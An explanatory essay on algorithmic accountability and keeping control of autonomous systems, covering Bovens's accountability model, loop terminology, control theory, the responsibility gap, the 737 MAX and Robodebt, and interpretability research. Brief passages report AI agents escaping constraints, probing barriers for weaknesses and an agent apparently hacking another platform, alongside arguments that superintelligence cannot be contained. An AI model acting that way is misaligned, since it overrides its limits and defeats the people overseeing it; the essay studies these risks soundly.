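# Algorithmic accountability: comprehensibility and predictability as conditions for keeping control of autonomous systems

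## What are algorithmic accountability and control?

Algorithmic accountability is the duty of the people and organisations behind decision-making software to answer for what it does. The software may rank buildings for fire inspection, score a defendant's risk of reoffending, steer a car or pay out money. Some of it is an *autonomous system*, which chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. *Control* over such a system is the ability to keep its behaviour within chosen limits, including by correcting or stopping it in time. Some policymakers would accept autonomous systems only if people can understand how they work (*comprehensibility*) and anticipate what they will do (*predictability*). People disagree about whether control depends on those two properties, and the debate is confusing because "accountable", "autonomous" and "explainable" are each used in several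 senses.

### Two lines of work

An early statement of the idea came from journalism, in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), which the computational journalism researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos wrote for Columbia Journalism Review. It examined software that officials and companies were using to sort people. For example, since 2007 New York City's education department had ranked about 15 percent of its teachers with a statistical model meant to isolate each teacher's contribution to pupils' learning. News organisations obtained the scores through a freedom-of-information request. The correlation between a given teacher's scores across different pupils or classes was only 24 percent, and outsiders could not work out why because they had no access to the criteria. In 2015 the legal scholar Frank Pasquale published *The Black Box Society: The Secret Algorithms That Control Money and Information*.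 In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica began its "Machine Bias" series, which, as Diakopoulos recounts in *The Algorithms Beat*, exposed racial bias in the risk scores that American courts used.

In many of these cases, an official could still intervene before the score had consequences, though this did not always make much difference. Data & Society's primer *Algorithmic Accountability* cites the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's argument that many occupations encourage people to defer to software even when there is evidence that it is wrong.

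People who worried about autonomous machines started instead from cases where no official was left to make the decision. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called for a ban on weapons that could select and attack targets without meaningful human supervision. It focused more on whether anyone could stop a machine than on why the machine had produced a given output.

Both concerns apply to the *AI agent*, an autonomous system built on a language model that plans steps and uses software tools to reach a goal set by a user. An agent can make decisions about people, as the teacher rankings did, and then carry them out, as a weapon does. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that such agents start transactions and make payments directly, but regulators wrote their rules for firms whose staff control the process and can foresee its risks.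 So both groups now ask who is accountable for an action that nobody approved, and whether that person could have understood or predicted it.

### Bovens's definition

Much of the literature takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union rather than software. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he traces the word to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, whereas citizens now demand an account from the authorities. For Bovens, accountability ties an *actor*, which must explain and justify what it has done, to a *forum*, which can question the actor and judge its answers. The actor may then face consequences.

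An imaginary online retailer lets an AI agent handle complaints. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, compares the claim with the refund policy, and pays or declines. No employee sees the case. In one month it declines several hundred claims for broken goods because the customers sent no photograph, although the policy does not require one.

The actor here is the retailer, and the forum is whoever is entitled to demand the account, perhaps a consumer regulator or a court. When the regulator writes, the retailer must list the declined claims and explain why the agent behaved as it did and why it was reasonable to let it. The regulator can then ask further questions, such as whether anyone checked the refusals and why it took a month. It may find the answers inadequate, judge that the retailer broke consumer law, and order repayment or impose a fine. Bovens does not require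 the regulator to punish anyone, but consequences must be possible, since otherwise the retailer is only volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" so as to include bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish but are good at obtaining redress.

The customers in the refund case don't fit this scheme well. They are the first to know that something has gone wrong, but they have the least power to make the retailer open its files. Bovens notes that groups of clients often lack the power to judge or sanction. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public as a third party beside actor and forum, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm.

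Accountability is distinct from transparency and narrower than control. If the retailer published its software and every refusal, it would be transparent, but nobody in particular would be questioning it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) attributes to Bovens's followers the view that transparency and explainability are necessary but not sufficient for accountability. A €200 ceiling on refunds controls the agent without anyone having to explain anything. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, which examines past conduct but also shapes future conduct, because actors who expect questions adjust in advance.

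Identifying the actor is harder than the example suggests. Outsiders struggle to find out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the "problem of many hands". A forum can hold the whole organisation responsible, or its head, or every member, or each individual in proportion to their part. With AI, the contributors are spread across different companies. The *developer* builds the system and the *deployer* puts it to use (EU law calls the developer the "provider"), and other firms may adapt the model in between. According to Reed and colleagues, the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how others will use it, while the retailer at the other end of the chain knows the use but may not know the weaknesses. This is presumably why the researcher Maranke Wieringa, in a 2020 definition quoted in *Computer Says No* (2021), describes algorithmic accountability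 as a "networked account" in which several actors must explain themselves over the life of a system.

The agent itself might be the actor. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) explores software that gives accounts and demands them from other software, and suggests that a rational agent would put more effort into goals it expects to be held accountable for. That works only if its designers have made it treat sanctions as something to avoid. A retailer's refund agent could usefully supply records and answer questions, but the retailer would still have to pay any fine.

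### Goals, means and loops

Reed and colleagues distinguish *goal autonomy*, the freedom to choose what to pursue, from *solution autonomy*, the freedom to choose how to pursue it. The retailer set the agent's goal, say to settle complaints cheaply and within the policy, but the agent decided on its own to insist on photographs. One hazard Reed and colleagues list is that an agent may put its user's aims ahead of the interests of others, such as customers.

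*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines "functional agency" by three conditions. A system must generate actions directed at an objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. A thermostat does not qualify, because it keeps heating and cooling by the same thresholds whatever happens. A system can meet all three conditions without choosing its own objective.

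Reed and colleagues hold that only the human user has goal autonomy. This seems right about who owns the goal, but ownership is less clear-cut when the goal is vague. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, leaves ownership of the goal with the human at all five levels of autonomy. The software only executes tasks at the lowest level, but as the levels rise it also forms tasks, then breaks down the goal, and at the top two levels interprets it. An agent told to "keep customers satisfied" has to decide what counts as satisfaction, which is close to choosing a goal. An older paper, *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007), records a view of autonomy as the ability to generate one's own goals. By that standard, the refund agent would not be autonomous, even though it moves money without supervision.

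A separate set of terms describes the human's role while the system runs. Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three kinds: those that attack only on a human command (human *in* the loop), those that attack under an operator who can override them (*on* the loop), and those that attack with no human input (*out of* the loop). Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the first two terms by the person's causal role rather than their position. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if they can redirect a process that would otherwise run to completion.

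A quick way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Suppose the agent drafts refunds and a clerk must approve each one. No refund is paid while the clerk is away, so the clerk is in the loop. If each refund instead goes out after ten minutes unless the clerk cancels it, refunds are still paid in the clerk's absence. Baum and Laux point out that these two arrangements are adjacent steps, five and six, on an older, widely used scale of automation, although the human's role differs in kind.

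Usage differs when no human is present as the system acts. Baum and Laux count a person as on the loop if she reads the log every Friday and changes the agent's instructions for the following week, or if she sets constraints beforehand and revises them as results come in. Neither arrangement lets her stop a particular refund before the customer has the money, so on the Human Rights Watch scheme the agent would be out of the loop for each payment. Constraints set beforehand are the system's *operating limits*, which define the tasks, places, times and conditions in which it may act. One machine can combine several arrangements. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm lane changes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene.

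These labels describe the person's position and give little indication of whether the person achieves anything. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it has become. They reserve "human oversight" for people who are prepared and able to intervene, whereas others apply the term to any arrangement in which named people monitor a system and can override or stop it. Human Rights Watch likewise classes a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is too limited to matter. The 2012 US directive on such weapons uses "autonomous weapon system" for both supervised and unsupervised weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2013). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how an AI agent asks its own user for approval, so the person who wants the job done is also the person meant to check it.

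### What there is to understand

A claim that a system is comprehensible needs to specify who understands what. Sources use the terms interpretability, intelligibility and explainability, and Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, found that policy documents use several of these terms interchangeably. Asking whether someone understands the model, a single decision, or the organisation that uses the model is more helpful than choosing between the terms.

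Suppose the retailer had used a simple scoring rule instead of a language model. A claim gets three points for a photograph, loses one point for every €100 of the price and two for each refund in the past year, and succeeds if the total is above zero. Anyone can understand this model. Williams and colleagues list the features that make it easy to understand: it is linear (each input counts at a constant rate), monotonic (an input never switches from helping to hurting) and sparse (there are few inputs). Its individual decisions are also easy to explain. If a customer has a photograph, an €80 kettle and two earlier refunds, the claim scores 3 − 0.8 − 4 = −1.8 and fails. With one earlier refund, it would have scored 0.2 and succeeded.

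A language model has no such table to read. One can ask the agent to explain a single decision, but the answer helps only if it is a *faithful explanation*, one that reports what actually produced the output. Reed and colleagues warn that the explanations these models give are plausible but have no necessary connection with the truth. Records can provide more limited help through *traceability*, which lets an investigator follow an action back to its inputs, the software version and the people responsible, even when nobody can say why the model weighed those inputs as it did.

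Even the plain scoring rule leaves out much of what a regulator would ask, such as who decided that an earlier refund should count for two points, whether anyone tested the rule on honest customers with bad luck, and who reads the complaints. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Diakopoulos lists human involvement among the things to disclose, including who directly controls an algorithm and who is accountable for it. He thinks disclosing the full source code is overkill in many if not most cases. *Accountability Capture* (2025) similarly finds that accountability regimes generally seek information about an organisation's processes as well as the activity on its systems. Understanding the people and processes behind the rule may be most useful to Bovens's forum, because the forum is judging the retailer's conduct.

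### Understanding without prediction, and the reverse

Comprehensibility and predictability are different properties, because a person can understand how a system works and still be unable to say what it will do. The standard example is the double pendulum, one rod hanging from another. A physics student can write down its equations of motion exactly, but for large swings a small error in measuring the starting position grows roughly exponentially, as δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt), where δ₀ is the initial error and λ the rate of growth. The forecast therefore stays within a tolerance *a* only until about t = (1/λ) ln(a/δ₀). Because this time grows only logarithmically with precision, if errors grow tenfold every second, measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three seconds.

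General anaesthetics are close to the reverse case. Anaesthetists know the concentration of a given gas at which half of patients will not move when the surgeon makes an incision, and they use it to set doses. Researchers still dispute how these gases produce unconsciousness. The prediction rests on long testing, so it gives a rate for patients like those already studied but no certainty about the next patient. Similarly, a retailer that had tested its agent on ten thousand old complaints might forecast next month's refusals quite well without knowing how the model works. It would have much less relevant evidence in the week of a product recall, when the complaints stop resembling the old ones.

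Nobody can forecast the pendulum's path for long, but anyone who knows its total energy can calculate a height it will never exceed. Similarly, if the payment software caps each refund at €200 and the agent cannot change that cap, the retailer knows that no refund will exceed €200, even though it cannot predict which refunds the agent will grant.

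## Why might keeping control require understanding and prediction?

A cap on refunds controls only the size of a payment. Most of what people want from an autonomous system is harder to specify in advance, so a person or another machine has to keep watching and correcting it. Engineers describe this as a loop in which the controller observes the system, predicts where it is heading, compares that with the goal, and intervenes if the two differ.

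The practical argument for comprehensibility and predictability is that this loop fails without them. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes forecasting AI failures as a research field, calls predictability a precondition for control. It argues that when a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, whether anyone could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether anyone can explain it afterwards.

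### The loop and the clock

An intervention is only useful if it arrives before the harm is irreversible. Counting from the moment the trouble starts, this means:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until irreversible harm

Suppose the retailer's refund agent starts paying fraudulent claims, and the fraudsters move the money out of reach after an hour. An alert goes off after 40 minutes, a manager takes 15 minutes to work out what it means, and the bank takes 10 minutes to freeze payments. The freeze comes after 65 minutes, five minutes too late, even though every part of the loop worked.

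Understanding and prediction reduce different terms of this sum. A manager who understands how the agent assesses claims might need five minutes instead of 15, reducing the total to 55. A manager who knew from earlier tests that the agent accepts doctored photographs could have blocked such claims before the first fraud, without needing the alert. Such preparation matters more when a system acts faster. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that merely involving a person guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

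Even a partial forecast of a system's behaviour can help an operator control it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 percent. For one of them, success can be predicted fairly well from how winding the road is. Two others fail in no simple pattern, and perhaps in no pattern at all. An operator can keep the first car off winding roads but has no comparable rule for a car whose failures look random, and so has less control over it.

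### A fault that the sensor never shows

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman gave control theory two definitions that make the argument more precise. A system is *controllable* if inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. It is *observable* if someone can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs over a finite time.

Take a machine with two internal quantities, x₁ and x₂, which should both stay near zero. At each step the operator can apply a push u, which affects both:

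x₁(t+1) = 0.5·x₁(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = 1.2·x₂(t) + u(t)

Without any push, x₁ halves at every step and x₂ grows by a fifth. If x₂ starts at 1, it reaches 8.9 at step 12 and passes 10 at step 13. We assume the machine breaks at 10. The machine is controllable because the effects of a push on x₁ and x₂ change at different rates, so two well-chosen pushes can bring the pair to any values.

Now suppose the only sensor reads x₁. Since x₂ does not appear in the equation for x₁, the readings are the same whatever x₂ does. Imagine two copies of the machine, one with x₂ starting at 1 and the other with x₂ starting at −1. An operator who follows any rule based on the readings will push both copies in exactly the same way, so the pushes do not change the difference in x₂ between them. That difference starts at 2 and grows by a fifth at each step, to more than 21 by step 13. At least one copy must then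 be beyond 10 in one direction or the other. No rule based on the readings can keep both copies within 10, and the operator cannot tell which copy they have.

A sensor that reads the sum x₁ + x₂ solves the problem, although it still gives only one number. If x₁ starts at 3 and x₂ at 1, and the operator does not push, the first reading is 4 and the second is 2.7. Had the whole first reading been x₁, the second would have been 2, because x₁ halves at each step. Each unit of x₂ in the first reading raises the second by 0.7, because x₂ is multiplied by 1.2 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.7 therefore means that x₂ started at 1 and is now 1.2. A push of −1.44 brings x₂ to zero on the next step. The same push moves x₁ to −0.69, but x₁ then returns toward zero on its own.

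To do this, the operator needed the right sensor and the figures 0.5 and 1.2, which together gave a model good enough for prediction. They did not need to know what x₁ and x₂ physically are or why one of them grows. A sensor reading only x₂ would have been enough to keep the machine safe. So control theory supports a fairly limited requirement, that the controller can observe and forecast whatever could grow out of control. This is difficult with an AI agent because nobody has equations like these for it, or a list of the quantities that might be growing unseen.

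### How much must a controller match?

The law of requisite variety, formulated in the 1950s by the British psychiatrist and cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances it faces. Suppose 12 kinds of disturbance can hit a system and the regulator has three responses. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, the regulator cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 12/3 = 4, so three responses are too few if only one outcome is acceptable.

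A supervisor with only a stop button can limit the harm from a machine far more complex than they are, provided the button works and stopping is safe. The law does not rule this out, although people sometimes read it that way. It assumes that the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes, whereas pressing a stop button always leads to the same outcome, a stopped machine. The supervisor still cannot use the button to steer the machine towards a particular good result.

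In 1970 Ashby and Roger Conant made a stronger claim in their paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If this held for human overseers, they would need a model of any AI system they wanted to keep in check. However, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, the proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so it leaves open whether other good regulators are models. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem depends on premises that are highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

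Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem. They define a "good set" of states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. A regulator counts as good if the good set contains some non-empty group of states that the combined system never leaves once it is there. Whenever this holds, an outside observer can consistently interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors change. But these beliefs may be trivial. In the example above, someone who does nothing regulates x₁ perfectly well, and the only "belief" the observer needs to attribute to them is that x₁ is somewhere in the safe range.

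Both theorems also concern whatever does the regulating, which may be a machine. The owner of a thermostat that contains a model of the room does not necessarily have such a model. The theorems are therefore weak support for requiring that *people* understand autonomous systems, and Kalman's definitions provide stronger support.

### The responsibility gap

There is also a moral argument. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they control, and that they control a machine only if they can predict its behavior. The manufacturer of an ordinary product transfers control to the operator through the manual, which describes what the product will do in normal use. An operator who accepts that description takes responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer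 is responsible, because candles are not expected to explode.

A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory has no such list. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift's average waiting time will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted this particular wait. Learning by trial and error makes some errors unavoidable, so Matthias does not regard them as product defects. He concludes that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can justly be blamed, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

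The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody could predict this wait" to "nobody is responsible". The manufacturer knew that a learning lift would sometimes strand people, even if it could not know whom or when. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the dangers. Accountability in Bovens's sense is also easier to maintain than blame, because a regulator can question the manufacturer and make it pay without finding that it foresaw the incident. The responsibility gap is most serious for criminal responsibility, which usually requires knowledge and intention.

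Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to say what would close the gap. They were writing about weapons, over which campaigners had demanded "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it was. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, since a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on controls very little, and they propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

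One condition is *tracking*, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and to have been different had these been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. They want tracking to be demonstrable, so somebody has to find out what the system would do in new cases, either by testing it on examples such as huskies in snow or by examining its internal workings.

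The other condition is *tracing*. It must be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person who helped design or use the system and was in a position to understand both what it could do and that others might hold them responsible for it. That person need not have been in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft will let her do her duty in an emergency. If she cannot check, or if the designers misled her, the responsibility moves to the designers. Logging a person's name would not satisfy this condition if that person had no means of understanding the system.

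The tracking view defines control more broadly than Kalman does. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts it with classic engineering accounts, which focus on the causal link between the controller and the machine. A system can be under human control even when its operator has no direct means of controlling it, so long as it responds to the reasons of its designers or of legislators. It can also be under control while pursuing bad aims.

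Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, go further and include human understanding in the definition of meaningful human control, together with the ability to intervene and the traceability of responsibility. They acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted. A definition that includes understanding cannot be used as evidence that control requires it, so that evidence has to come from cases.

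### Two failures: the 737 MAX and Robodebt

The Boeing 737 MAX better supports the argument. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the aircraft's horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manual. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor was wrong and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew could feel what the aircraft was doing, but they had not been told about MCAS. They brought the nose back up more than 20 times before they lost control and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

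Still, two other flights complicate the lesson. The previous evening, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. They knew no more about MCAS, but they cut the power to the motor that moved the tail, a standard step for a runaway stabiliser, and landed safely. They could control the aircraft without understanding the fault because cutting the power worked whatever the cause. Then, in March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced MCAS after Boeing and the US aviation regulator had sent out instructions. They also cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. After they restored the power, the software pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

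Knowledge of the mechanism was thus neither strictly necessary nor sufficient, though it would surely have given the Lion Air crew a better chance. Response time also mattered. The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, whereas federal guidance assumed four. Boeing had in effect misjudged the "time to decide" in the control loop because it failed to predict the pilots' behavior, rather than the software's.

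Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, shows how little comprehensibility can achieve by itself. From 2016 the government used software to compare the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where details were missing, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as each fortnight's income. A woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits, would have an annual income of A$26,000. The software would assign her A$1,000 for every fortnight, even those when she earned nothing. It would then flag her as having underreported her income and send her a notice for a debt she would have to disprove.

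The method averages income by dividing by 26, so it is easy to understand and to predict that it will wrong people with irregular work. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that it was not consistent with the law. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected debts that rested on averaging, but the department did not appeal and kept relying on averaging alone until late 2019. By then it had demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 found the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

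Officials had the observations and could easily have made the forecast. The loop failed at the comparison with the goal, because the scheme was meant to save money and looked successful by that measure, and at the intervention, because nobody with the power to stop the scheme was willing to. There was no forum able to impose consequences. Comprehensibility did eventually help, since lawyers and journalists could show exactly what was wrong with the arithmetic. This would have been much harder with an opaque model that had the same error rate.

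### Employees, dogs and lithium

A common objection is that people already control many things they don't understand. Managers don't know exactly what their employees are thinking, dog owners know little about how dogs' brains work, and doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work.

In "Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions" (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that regulators should care more about whether an AI system has proved accurate for a specific task than about whether anyone can explain it, and that they should confine it to uses for which such evidence exists. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone could explain how it worked, and they have used lithium to treat bipolar disorder for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Many treatments with convincing explanations, meanwhile, have turned out to be useless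 or harmful.

This is a strong argument against insisting on comprehensibility, but not against predictability, because London would replace the explanation with a well-tested forecast. The comparison works best for systems that resemble drugs. Lithium has the same chemistry in every patient and does not change after the trial. A developer may update an AI agent every few weeks, and users will give it tasks that no trial included. An explanation is most valuable in such cases because it may indicate whether the old evidence still applies. The wolf classifier, for example, would have passed any trial that drew its pictures from the same collection.

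Reed and colleagues reply that AI agents are less predictable than employees because they do not reach decisions the way people do. An agent imitates causal reasoning and may mistake a correlation for a cause. It may also accept risks that its user would not, without the user noticing. A manager can guess fairly well what a new clerk will find outrageous because the manager grew up among people like the clerk. A clerk also fears dismissal and processes perhaps fifty claims a day, whereas an agent might process fifty thousand.

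But employers also set spending limits and require two signatures on large payments, just as dog owners use leads and fences. These measures don't require understanding the clerk or the dog, and the retailer can apply them to software. The best form of the objection, it seems to me, is that control requires much less understanding of a system when a reliable barrier keeps the worst outcome tolerable. It still requires understanding the barrier, which an agent may study for weaknesses in a way that a dog does not. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may break free of constraints that stand between it and its goal, and they cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked another platform by itself.

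### What mathematics rules out

Some researchers argue that trying to keep control of advanced AI is hopeless because no one can ever verify that such a system is safe. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, claims that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and regards anything below 100 percent safety as insufficient where human survival is at stake. He grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified and is "fully controllable". The systems that governments and companies use today fall between that program and a superintelligence, and he leaves the easier and average cases to future work.

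The mathematical core of such claims is a result about computer programs in general. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a preprint whose journal version appeared in 2021, ask whether there could be a program, Harm, that examines any other program and its input and always answers correctly whether running it would harm people. Their proof that there could not takes a few lines:

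1. Take any program T and input I. Build a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
2. This new program harms people exactly when T finishes.
3. So Harm, applied to the new program, would reveal whether T finishes on I.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question correctly for every T and I. Harm therefore cannot exist.

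Rice's theorem (1953) generalises the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Whether a program "never harms anyone" is therefore *undecidable*, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer for all programs.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct verdict "for all programs", but some programs can still be proved harmless, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes reaches no verdict. A regulator could approve only the systems that such a checker proves safe. This would exclude some harmless systems, but the regulator would never approve a dangerous one, assuming that the definition of "safe" was right.

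Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, for instance in train scheduling. They doubt that this helps with a superintelligence, which would have to run arbitrary programs on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue instead that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties rather than try to verify whatever training produces. They note that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and always finishes. If its input has L bits, one could in principle verify it by checking all 2ᴸ possible inputs, so the problem is decidable. Checking them all is infeasible in practice, since even 100 bits give about 10³⁰ inputs.

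Melo and colleagues' less demanding solution is a filter. A second function checks each output before release, and if the output fails, the system returns a harmless default instead. The combined system's output therefore always passes the check, whatever the network does. The retailer's €200 cap is a filter of this kind, and it is easy to write because "more than €200" is simple to define. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is writing the checking function, and nobody knows how to write one for "treats customers fairly".

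In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a single-author preprint, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) disputes that finite machines escape the problem. He argues that a guarantee must hold for whatever the system turns itself into, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next self-modification. He accepts that a fixed system can be verified at one instant. He also discusses workarounds, such as accepting only changes that come with a checkable proof, but says they sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. For most of the systems that governments now regulate, an engineer would readily accept those sacrifices. A railway operator can verify its signalling software, prevent it from altering itself, and repeat the verification whenever the supplier delivers a new version.

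## Can people understand why an AI system acted as it did?

Suppose the regulator asks the retailer why its agent declined a claim for a broken kettle. If the retailer had used the simple points rule, a clerk could redo the sum. With a language model, the retailer has to produce an explanation afterwards, either by asking the model or by running a second program that analyses it. With a simple model, people can see the actual rule, so the main doubt is whether they can follow it. An explanation produced afterwards may be easy to follow but wrong about what the model did.

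### Following a model by hand

In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" (2016), the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton used *simulatability* for a strict form of understanding, in which a person can take the input and work through every calculation to the model's output in a reasonable time. A supposedly simple type of model may not meet this standard. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with thousands of inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

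Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued in "Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" (2017) that designers should test such claims instead of trusting their own intuition. In the best test, real users do their real task, for example doctors making diagnoses. A less demanding test gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. The least demanding test involves no people and measures a stand-in such as the number of rules, which is useful only if earlier experiments have linked it to what people can do. According to "Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction" (2021), researchers most commonly test whether people can predict the model's behaviour in new circumstances.

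*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) provides some of that evidence. It reports a study that asked 1,000 participants to run a model on a given input, and to say what the model would predict after a small change to an input whose result they already knew. Accuracy on these tasks fell as the number of operations rose. The refund rule takes about five operations, whereas a linear credit model with 300 inputs takes about 600, so nobody will work through it by hand even though each step is simple.

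### Seeing the model and missing the mistake

Being able to predict a model's output is useful for control only if it helps people do something, such as notice when the model is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. Some participants used a model with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area), and others used one with eight. Half saw how much weight the model gave each input, while the other half saw only its prediction. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models predicted the same rounded price, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

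The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model and served as a comparison group. The rest guessed what their model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People with the visible two-input model guessed its predictions best. But they followed it no more closely than people followed the hidden eight-input model, although on ordinary apartments they would have done better to copy the model's prediction than to adjust it.

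The more important result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so they priced it $700,000 above an otherwise identical apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the weights, including the one for bathrooms, stayed closer to this inflated price than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

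In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overload people with information and distract them from the apartment itself. That fits the first two experiments, in which participants who saw the eight-input model's weights had the most numbers on the screen and were the worst at simulating the model and estimating prices.

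The participants were laypeople doing one task with one kind of model, and a professional who used it every day might learn where it fails. The clear model did help the researchers, who had time to look for its weaknesses. They could design the three-bathroom trap because they could read the bathroom weight and see what effect it would have. A clear model therefore seems better suited to a regulator who examines a system for a month than to a clerk who has a minute per case.

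### Dividing up a loan score

Companies use complicated models because a points rule cannot process a customer's letter, and often because they believe a complicated model will be more accurate. These models need a separate explanation, which is often an *attribution*, a number for each input that gives its share of the result. A popular method uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members.

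Take a lender's model that scores an applicant 50 with no information about her, 70 with her income only, 40 with her debt only and 45 with both. The two inputs together changed the score by −5. To divide up this change, one adds the inputs in each possible order and averages what each contributes:

| Order | Income contributes | Debt contributes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 70 − 50 = +20 | 45 − 70 = −25 | −5 |
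| Debt first | 45 − 40 = +5 | 40 − 50 = −10 | −5 |
| Average | +12.5 | −17.5 | −5 |

The lender can now tell her that income raised her score by 12.5 and debt lowered it by 17.5. Twenty inputs have about a million combinations, so software usually estimates the averages from a sample.

Suppose the pass mark is 60. The attribution doesn't show whether the applicant would pass if she paid off her debt. She might expect that doing so would remove the −17.5 and bring her to 62.5, but none of the four scores is for a person with her income and no debt. The 70 is the score when the model has no figure for her debt, a condition that software commonly simulates by averaging over other applicants' debts. Without debt, she might score 55 or 90.

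The averages also don't show how the inputs interact. Her income was worth 20 points on its own but only 5 once the model had her debt. Another model might give 62.5 with income only, 32.5 with debt only, and still 45 with both. In that model, income is worth 12.5 points whether it is added before or after debt, yet the attribution is the same. Someone who wanted to predict how the lender's model would treat the next applicant would need to know which of these models it was.

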